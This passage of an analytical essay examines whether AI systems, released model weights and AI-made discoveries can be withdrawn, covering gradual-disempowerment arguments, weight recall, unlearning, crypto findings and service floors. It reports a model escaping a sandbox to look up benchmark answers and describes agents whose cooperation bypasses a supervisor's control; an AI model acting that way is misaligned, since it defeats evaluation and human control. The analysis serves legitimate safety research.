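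The refunds restored the money, but some people had spent years in fear of debt collectors or had borrowed to pay. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The later settlements compensate for harm that nobody can undo.

Repayment also couldn't make people trust the agency's next letter. A welfare agency has to recover some genuine overpayments, and it depends on most recipients accepting that its figures are right. After Robodebt, they had good reason to doubt even a correct notice. The agency can show its calculations and offer a quick appeal to an official who can cancel the debt, but it will probably need to send correct notices for years before people stop assuming they are wrong.

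Giving decisions back to people does not guarantee that the decisions will be lawful. The agency's earlier practice was also unreliable. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the agency had for many years, starting well before Robodebt, used another unlawful method of spreading wages across fortnights.

### C2000 and constructed irreversibility

The Dutch police, fire and ambulance services share a radio network called C2000, which uses a European digital radio standard called Tetra. In November 2001, the government formally decided to launch the network. In *Beyond the 'point of no return'*, Hommels and Egyedi (2010) use archives and interviews to argue that the Netherlands had already passed the point of no return in the mid-1990s, when Tetra was still being developed and the national network did not yet exist.

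Hommels and Egyedi call this "constructed irreversibility" because a series of government choices, rather than the technology itself, made the project irreversible. The Netherlands was a small market, and designing its own network would have been far too expensive, so it joined the European effort. They date the Dutch choice of Tetra to around 1994. After that, any alternative would presumably have meant finding another manufacturer and giving up radios that could work with those of neighbouring countries. By 2001 ministers could still legally reject the project, but they had few alternatives.

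"Point of no return" may be too strong. Nobody tried to leave in 1998, so nobody knows what leaving would have cost, and a historian who knows how a project ended can easily think the outcome was settled early. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the formal decision came well after the choices that mattered. Irreversibility also has advantages, as Hommels and Egyedi discuss. For instance, a manufacturer is more likely to develop equipment for a customer who can't easily leave. C2000 still uses Tetra, and a contributor to the Dutch trade magazine Computable describes fierce arguments over whether 5G should replace it.

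A public body could lose the ability to take functions back from AI in the same way. If it lets its training course lapse, stops recording the reasons for decisions and signs contracts that assume automatic answers, it may be unable to do without the AI system by the time it votes on whether to "adopt" it.

None of these three systems was modern AI. The voting machines counted votes, Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and C2000 carries voice calls. People could state exactly what each system did, and such a function is much easier to take back than a judgment that no official has made for a decade. Recent withdrawals of AI by public bodies have also been easier tests, because alternatives were available. The Southeast Asian hospital that closed its chatbot and the Pentagon, when it dropped Claude, both had other software to use. In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said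 the city would shut down a chatbot that had wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. The city also provided the chatbot's information in other ways, so no office had to resume a lost function. Nobody seems to have documented a public body taking back decisions from modern AI after its own staff had stopped making them.

### When people lose their leverage

In the Dutch and Australian cases, people outside government forced its hand. They could do so because courts, officials and ministers still had reasons to listen to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove many of those reasons, without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in ability. Their argument has six steps:

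1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people's interests, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where markets or governments already reward harmful results, AI may produce those results more efficiently.
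5. A loss in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people, for example, can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising.
6. If this continues, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and in the worst case can't secure their own survival.

Businesses and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses have to employ people and please them. Governments tax wages, which gives them a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines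 would need its citizens even less.

If AI does the producing, workers can no longer stop production by striking. People who wanted their old roles back would have lost the means of insisting on them, even if they still had the knowledge and money to resume them. Competition makes this loss harder to prevent, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

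"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". Reversal would plausibly get harder as institutions depended less on people, but the paper doesn't establish that it would become impossible, because it doesn't measure how much leverage people need or how fast they would lose it. The paper's comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that institutions can outlive some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes wages and needs workers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither. Retired people similarly keep their political influence without working, but they live in countries where human officials count the votes and carry out the results.

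Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include the feedback that speeds up the loss but leave out the feedback that could slow it, such as organised resistance. Jedlička expects countries to take different paths, some of which may reverse. Workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers broke them in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, while the textile workers had less and failed to keep the machines out. These cases give good reason to expect resistance, but much less reason to expect it to succeed after people's work has lost its value.

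### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

The strongest published objection is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that humans would still own the companies, land and computers, so all the income would go to human owners. If AI systems did somehow earn money of their own, governments could tax it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would also keep their formal powers. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, these leaders could ask them for honest warnings about where events were heading and agree to change course. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users did not intend. Davidson guesses that if misalignment is solved, all humans losing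 power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to support people makes them dependent on the state at a time when the state has less need of them, which moves the problem from the economy to politics. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that ownership may not amount to control. An owner who insists on approving every decision will lose to one who gives an AI system a goal and leaves it alone, so owners will hand over more and more decisions even if every system is obedient. Formal authority can survive without real power, as in Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings lost their powers largely through civil war, revolution and the threat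 of more, so the example is poor evidence that rulers would lose power without noticing.

Davidson's objection convincingly answers the claim that every human would lose power. Mowshowitz shows how that could happen, though not why a small group with so much to lose would fail to agree on limits. But the objection gives everyone else little reassurance. A few hundred owners and officials might be able to give power back to the population, and the population would have no way to make them do it. In Pols and Romijn's terms, the loss would be irreversible for the population but not for its rulers.

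Davidson also argues that because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, with help from AI. That is sensible if they notice the loss while their votes and work still count. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might not notice, because the economy could be growing fast while public services improve. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come within a few years, well before the harm is visible. If Hommels and Egyedi are right about C2000, such a point can also pass before anyone has made a formal decision. Governments still can't determine from these arguments how much dependence on AI is too much.

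### A threshold that nobody has measured

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" below which an institution can no longer rebuild its human expertise by ordinary means. Rebuilding would take so much money for so long that the institution would never choose it after comparing the cost with that of a highly capable AI system. Officials would keep their titles and votes but couldn't effectively challenge the AI's recommendations.

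In Sahoo's mathematical model, C is an institution's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions it delegates. From one year to the next, capacity changes as follows:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

U is 1 in a year when the human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the loss from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgment therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. In the simulations, institutions cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years. It takes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 years with faster ones.

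These figures are not forecasts, because the equations leave the threshold as a symbol without a value, and the rates of loss come from studies of other things, such as outsourcing, prison privatisation and memory. A more serious problem is that the equation for capacity has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise, even if the institution stops using AI and hires more experts. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. Sahoo reports that the threshold appears under all three sets of rates, but no choice of rates could test whether institutions recover.

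Sahoo also cites the US federal budget as evidence, arguing that spending on prevention fell after the 2008 financial crisis and never returned to its earlier level. Sahoo puts this spending at $150 billion in 2007, or about 86% of the federal total. The government spent more than $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion would be closer to 5%. Even with the right percentages, a fall in spending would not show that the government had lost the ability to rebuild, and AI played no part in the fall.

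The threshold is best treated as a hypothesis, and Sahoo lists finding its level as an open research question. The paper suggests measures that researchers could use to detect an office losing capacity, such as how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long experts stay in their posts. To find a threshold, researchers would also need to follow offices that had lost different amounts of capacity and then tried to rebuild, and record which succeeded and what rebuilding cost.

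## Can released models or published knowledge be recalled?

Unlike restaffing a benefits office, recalling a released model or published knowledge means taking something away from people who already have it. Many of them are unknown to whoever released it, and some are determined to keep it.

People might want to recall weights, methods or discoveries. Weights are a file that people can copy exactly. Methods for building models, such as rewarding good answers during training, are recorded in papers and code and remembered by the engineers who use them. Discoveries made with AI, such as a flaw in an encryption scheme, stay true even if people switch off every AI system. In each case, people can try to find the copies, delete them, make them useless, or wait for something better to surpass them.

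### How fast does a model spread?

Moonshot put the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face on 4 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Its predecessor, K3, has the same number of parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so K3.1 Pro is probably about as large. 问舟 estimates 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 5.6 terabytes at 16 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026).

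A 1.56-terabyte file contains 12.48 trillion bits. Transferring it over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes about three and a half hours.

| Connection speed | 1.56 terabytes | 5.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours | 5.2 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes | 75 minutes |

Real transfers take longer because connections rarely run at full speed for hours. But the smaller version fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, which one person can hand to another without using a network.

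Running the model is harder than storing it. 问舟 writes that a single home computer has practically no chance of running it. A server with eight 288-gigabyte AI chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, though people can rent one by the hour. Controls on chips could therefore stop some holders from using their copies, but not from keeping them. American export controls alone would not be enough, because the Chinese company Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own chips, according to TechNode.

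It is unclear how many people have K3.1 Pro. On release day its download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, displayed 60 likes and no download count. KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reports that a smaller predecessor passed 400,000 downloads in one month. That number is a poor estimate of how many people hold a complete copy, because Hugging Face counts requests for certain of a model's files. One company's servers can account for thousands of "downloads", and Hugging Face can't count the copies that people pass to each other.

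### Why does recall fail when many people have a copy?

Suppose that 1,000 people and firms hold the weights, and that each has a 99% chance of deleting its copy, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance that every copy is deleted, each holder's chance of complying would have to be 99.93%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Firms that receive the same court order will mostly obey it together, which makes it more likely that every copy is deleted. But an average of ten copies survive either way, and full deletion is impossible if even one holder is a criminal who will never delete the file. The remaining holders can also share their copies. If each passes on one copy at a time over a one-gigabit connection, and every recipient does the same, the number of copies doubles every three and a half hours, so ten become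 more than a thousand in about a day.

The value of a recall that removes 99% of the copies depends on the harm. If thousands of casual users are making fake nude photographs of their classmates, a recall that leaves ten copies in obscure places would prevent most of the harm, at least until the copies spread again. If the worry is that one group will use the model to attack a power grid, the recall helps only if that group loses the model.

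### What can licences, removals, deletion orders and unlearning reach?

A developer can change a model's licence. K3's licence already requires large businesses that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. By Willison's account, this applies to those that earn more than $20 million in any twelve months, including their affiliates' earnings. Willison also found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day he wrote about its release. Such companies have customers and reputations to protect, so many would probably stop offering K3 if Moonshot withdrew permission. Whether Moonshot could withdraw it from people who already have the weights depends on the licence's wording and on national law. Stricter terms on a new version don't automatically apply to an old one, and somebody planning a crime will ignore the terms of either version.

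Hosting sites can remove a model's page, but this mostly affects people who don't care enough to search for a copy. In August 2024 the American company Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that fetched the model from that address failed until somebody changed the address, but users soon put up a mirror, so the model remained easy to get. People make such duplicates even when nobody is threatening a removal. For example, an outside account's page carries the description of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, labeled as a duplicate of the company's own.

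Courts and regulators can order deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures, as well as some of the pictures. In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the commission also required the company to tell third parties to delete what they had received. Orders like these work reasonably well when a few known companies hold all the copies. An order against Moonshot could cover its own computers and perhaps those of its business partners, but an American court has little power over a hobbyist in Brazil and cannot name a holder it doesn't know about. Even when inspectors can confirm that a file has been deleted from one disk, they can't confirm that its owner has no copy on another.

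Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that material, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. Both approaches produce a new set of weights but don't change copies of the old set that other people already have. Unlearning is therefore useful when a provider hosts the model and can replace the only version customers reach, but it does little once strangers have downloaded the weights.

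The methods that need less computation also have trouble removing knowledge from any version that the developer releases afterwards. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested methods that aim to remove knowledge without making the model worse at other things. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. This rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each, because the unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them removed the change. People often compress large models to save memory, so they could undo this kind of unlearning unintentionally.

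### Removing dangerous material before release

Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. By then the company had lost control of the weights, though it could still change its next model.

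*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it gave them more training after the initial stage. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming material.

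Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice despite its built-in protections. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, the released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

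That is a small reduction for a model that anyone can download. Maier credits Moonshot with publishing a rare comparison of the same model with and without the material, but adds that outsiders can't check an internal test. Moonshot argues that the release should not extend what AI can already do in hacking, because K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts seem to have mattered by that standard. Constantin reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, which is higher than the released version scored but lower than the uncut version.

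Filtering dangerous material out of training data can work better for some subjects than for others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained without text related to biological weapons resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Hacking is probably a harder case because it uses much the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it can already do most of what is needed to exploit it.

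Filtering before release has a large practical advantage over every form of recall because only one party has to act. If Moonshot regrets training the version that scored 90.5%, it can delete that version, provided nobody has stolen a copy.

### Can anyone take back a method?

Methods are harder to trace than weights because no particular file contains them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training K3 further by trial and reward in hundreds of subjects at once. An engineer who read it could try the same approach elsewhere, leaving no copy to delete.

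In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article was based on public sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. Even if a court delays one publisher, it can't stop everyone else who is able to work out the same information.

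Keeping a method unpublished may delay its spread for longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what is essentially the RSA encryption method, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently in 1977 and published it. GCHQ had a four-year lead in a field where few people were working. AI methods might stay secret for less time, because many companies are looking for the same improvements and their engineers change jobs.

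A method can become useless if the people who know it lack the means to apply it. A recipe for training a very large model is of little value to someone with ten chips. Methods also go out of date, but usually because better ones have replaced them, which does not make AI less capable.

### A discovery outlives the system that made it

RSA is still widely used to encrypt data and sign documents. Each user publishes a large number, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who could factor that number into the two primes could read the user's messages and sign in the user's name. In a 1024-bit key, the published number has about 309 digits.

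In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing cost. The attacks are still demanding, and Antipov reports that a single forgery takes four billion requests, presumably to the device that holds the key.

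If Google deleted the agents, the keys would be just as weak, because a programmer who understands the attacks can carry them out without AI. The discovery cannot be undone, but people can replace the weak keys, and they began doing so long before the discovery. US standards stopped allowing federal agencies to create signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013, and Kovacs reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure against the new attacks. A website can install a longer key in minutes. An electricity meter or door lock with a 1024-bit key built into its chip may need a technician or a new chip, so the danger will last until the slowest owners have replaced their keys.

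A flawed technology is easiest to replace before anyone depends on it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering as protection against future quantum computers. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, working largely on its own. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack cut the number of operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presents the attack together with a paper that includes working code, so nobody can take the discovery back. Nobody needed to, because HAWK was still a candidate and its designers withdrew it after confirming the weakness.

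Replacing an encryption key doesn't protect data that someone has already copied. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) considers what weaker RSA would mean for encrypted copies saved today. If a spy recorded a hospital's encrypted traffic in 2012 and can factor its old key in 2030, the spy can read those patients' records even if the hospital has since changed its key. Signatures are easier to protect, since a computer can refuse any new document signed with an old key. Old documents then need independent proof of their date, such as a copy in a trusted archive, because otherwise a forger could sign a new document with the old key and backdate it.

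People also have to guess how much safety margin the replacement needs. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics chips, then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge, in ten days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that ordinary computers still cannot break 2048-bit keys. But *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) describes another attack from that month that lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses.

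*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported rumours by the end of November that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected "some cryptography currently in use", but they did not name the cryptography and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence of a break. Whatever the findings are, telling the agencies before the public gives some owners time to replace weak cryptography. That time ends when somebody else makes the same discovery, as happened to GCHQ, and other companies could make it with their own models.

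### Could people uninvent AI?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, disputes the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The argument rests on tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and from each other and cannot fully put into words.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, that a country cannot copy a bomb quickly from documents alone. The Soviet Union had detailed reports from spies at Los Alamos, and Britain had scientists who had worked there, yet the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that their computer programs could not settle every question about a design. Designers also needed judgement, which they acquired over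 years of tests and work with older colleagues. If design stopped and nobody trained successors, that judgement would be lost when the designers died, and anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to reinvent part of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a qualified sense. Unlike the first designers, people reinventing the bomb would know that it is possible, and they would have the surviving documents and better computers. Delays are also partly due to the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium, so the time a country took to build a bomb doesn't reliably show how much skill it lacked. Still, American engineers' trouble remaking Fogbank supports the main argument that such skill can be lost.

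The argument fails for a model whose weights are public. A trained model can do things its developers could not write down as rules, such as judging which part of a program is likely to contain a bug, but that skill is stored in a file. Copying the file takes no apprenticeship, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. It even includes whatever made the original work without its makers' knowledge, which the Fogbank records lacked. Running a model on a large server takes some skill, but Moonshot AI's download page supplies commands for installing the software and starting the model, and many thousands of engineers could do the rest.

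Copies could still disappear through neglect, because storage costs money and most people will delete K3.1 Pro when they have something better. Software and chips will change too, so somebody in 2060 may need to write a program that imitates the computers of 2026. These problems are more likely to make the model inconvenient to use than to eliminate it, since it takes only one archive to keep the file and one capable programmer to make it run.

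Uninvention is more plausible for the ability to build the next model. Moonshot's announcement outlines the training but, as Maier notes, omits the training data and the amount of computation used. Much of what the company's engineers learned from failed runs is probably not written down. If every company stopped training large models and the teams dispersed, a new team thirty years later might have to repeat many of those failures.

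But released models can now do some of this work too. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve another model by training it. In the results that 问舟 lists, K3.1 Pro scored 36.5 and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.8. These scores suggest that part of the skill of building models is now in files that people can copy, and that this part will grow, though they don't mean that either model could manage a training run as large as the one that produced it. A halt to training would therefore make the skill die out only if it came before open-weight models were good at AI research.

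### When is it enough for a model to go out of date?

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, its best language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent from scratch for $672. Copies of GPT-2 are still widely available, but recalling them would achieve little, because almost any recent model is more useful to a spammer.

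Optimists expect something similar for today's open-weight models. They think companies with closed models can find and fix software flaws before attackers get a free model of the same strength, and that defenders will have a better model by the time attackers do. Moonshot itself argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

This depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while three other leading closed models scored 53. Newer closed models soon widened the gap. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December.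 In mid-October, before K3.1 Pro came out, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

A single number of months leaves out large differences between subjects. In 问舟's list, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 against 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of practical command-line work, but 38.1 against 68.1 on a version of that test for scientific work. On BioMysteryBench, a biology test, it scored 80.6, against 78.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Defenders who rely on having a better model than the attackers may therefore have a large lead in one field and none in another.

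Even a long lead protects only people who use it. Moonshot's hacking test used flaws that were already public, which owners can usually remove by installing an update. In 2030, K3.1 Pro will still be able to exploit many of them on any machine that nobody has updated. A bank that installs updates within days can reasonably expect old models to become harmless to it. But a small hospital with a scanner on its network that no longer gets updates remains at risk until somebody replaces the scanner, even if other people have newer models.

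For some harms, victims have no defence that improves with time. For example, an image generator from 2022 can, with some adaptation, already make convincing fake nude photographs of a real person, and the arrival of better generators doesn't make it less harmful. Detection software may prove that a picture is fake, but many victims suffer from its circulation whether or not people believe it is real.

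Biological weapons are the most serious case. If a future open-weight model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, its instructions would work just as well ten years later, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed with routine updates as software flaws can. Better AI might help design a vaccine, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to billions of people. Governments could try to make the instructions useless by controlling the supplies needed to follow them, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order. This is the same kind of remedy as replacing weak keys, but it has to work in every country that sells DNA for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

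## How can AI be withdrawn while essential services continue?

Any organisation can switch off its own copy of a published model, even though nobody can recall every copy. But it may be afraid to do so if finding people to do the work would take months. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

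Ireland's public health service faced a similar problem, though one that didn't involve AI, when it shut down its computer systems on 14 May 2021 to contain a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. The attackers released a decryption key six days later, but the service needed until 21 September to restore 99% of its applications. Irish hospitals had the advantage of waiting for systems they already had, whereas a hospital that gives up its AI permanently has to replace it with something else.

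### A risk ceiling and a service floor

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes a definition of reversibility for groups of AI agents that work together. It covers both stopping a harm and keeping a service going. A group is reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of its abilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful work under fresh authority.

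Let h be the system's history so far and J an intervention that the supervisor is authorised and able to make. Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that a specified harm still happens within a set period, allowing for stated ways in which the agents might adapt. Service(J) is the useful work that continues. Somebody chooses a ceiling for the risk, ε, and a floor for the service, u. The interventions that respect both limits form the set

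F(h) = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

The system remains reversible as long as this set contains at least one intervention. An old control can stop working without making the system irreversible, provided that another has replaced it by then.

Han and Boyle imagine a delivery operation in which planning agents issue routes, checking agents verify them, dispatching agents send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it while deliveries continue elsewhere. Then the checkers start to keep verified routes as reusable plans, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. The operation gets faster, and its routine deliveries still comply with the rules. But when the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep driving into it because, with each agent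 doing only its own job, a checker has sent an old plan through a repaired link to a dispatcher.

Han and Boyle call the old control "operable but ineffective". The supervisor can still withhold routes, but this no longer closes the region.

In a second version of the story, the operation adds a dispatch gate before the old control fails. The interface that sends out vehicles now accepts a request only if it comes with a current authorisation for that region. The checkers can keep their old plans, since a plan without an authorisation doesn't move a vehicle. With invented numbers, a ceiling of 1% and a floor of 80% of normal deliveries, the options might look like this:

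| Intervention | Chance that a vehicle enters the closed region | Deliveries that continue | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after they learn | 70% | 90% | No |
| Dispatch gate, after they learn | 0.5% | 85% | Yes |
| Total shutdown | 0% | 0% | No |

Total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero, so an off switch alone never makes a system reversible in this sense. Han and Boyle still accept shutdown as legitimate when nothing safer is available. However, their measure of risk covers only harms specified beforehand, and a shutdown can cause others. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is supporting a person or holding something hazardous, which may need to put its load down or hand over to a human before it stops.

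Han and Boyle concede that the hard part is identifying the gate before someone discovers the bypass, and that new forms of cooperation could get around any single gate. They suggest recording, for each control, what it blocks, what it assumes, and which system changes should trigger a new test. For the gate, these changes would include any new communication link and any case where an agent passes on its authority to dispatch.

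All of this is a research proposal that nobody has tested in the field. Han and Boyle outline an experiment that would copy one group of agents into several branches, let each branch learn differently, and then apply the same restriction to all of them. Until someone runs this experiment, the definition is mainly useful for planning, because anyone who uses it has to specify how much service must continue after a stop. Proposals for off switches often leave this out.

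### A thousand scans a day

Han and Boyle's floor refers to work that the agents continue to do. If a hospital stops using AI altogether, people or other software have to keep the service above that floor.

Take an invented hospital network in which AI reads 1,000 scans a day, seven days a week. The managers discover a serious fault and switch the AI off. The remaining staff can read 600 scans a day, and retraining adds 10 a day each week. They fall behind by 400 scans a day in the first week, 390 in the second, and so on, until the gap closes after 40 weeks. By then the backlog is

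7 × (400 + 390 + … + 10) = 57,400 scans

If staff read scans in the order they arrive, a patient scanned at that point waits about eight weeks for a result. To clear the backlog, staff must be able to read more scans each day than arrive. If retraining continues at the same pace, they catch up 81 weeks after the switch-off.

| Scans a day that staff can read at the switch-off | Weeks until the gap closes | Backlog by then |
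|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 128,100 |
| 600 | 40 | 57,400 |
| 700 | 30 | 32,550 |
| 800 | 20 | 14,700 |
| 900 | 10 | 3,850 |

The backlog grows roughly with the square of the initial gap, because a larger gap adds more unread scans each day and also takes longer to close. The first reserve staff therefore help the most. Raising the starting capacity from 600 to 700 cuts the backlog by nearly 25,000 scans, while going from 900 to 1,000 cuts it by fewer than 4,000.

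These figures are probably optimistic because they leave out resignations and the time teaching takes away from reading scans. If teaching reduces the experienced staff's output by 50 scans a day throughout, the gap takes 45 weeks to close and the backlog reaches 72,450.

But staff don't have to read scans in order. If 200 of each day's 1,000 scans are urgent, they can read those the same day and let the others wait. With a floor of 200 urgent scans a day, the network can switch off its AI immediately. With a floor of all 1,000, it has to wait 40 weeks. So whoever sets the floor largely decides whether anyone can use the switch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to keep up a defined minimum service during an interruption, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. A floor well below normal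 service seems right, but the routine scans can't wait long, because some will show cancers.

### A second supplier

The easiest preparation is often a contract with another AI supplier. Much of the switch can be automatic. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a design in which software detects that the main provider has become slow or unreliable and checks that the alternative complies with current policy, including rules on where data may go. The software then sends the task to the alternative and checks the result. If it runs out of options, it stops or refers the task to a person.

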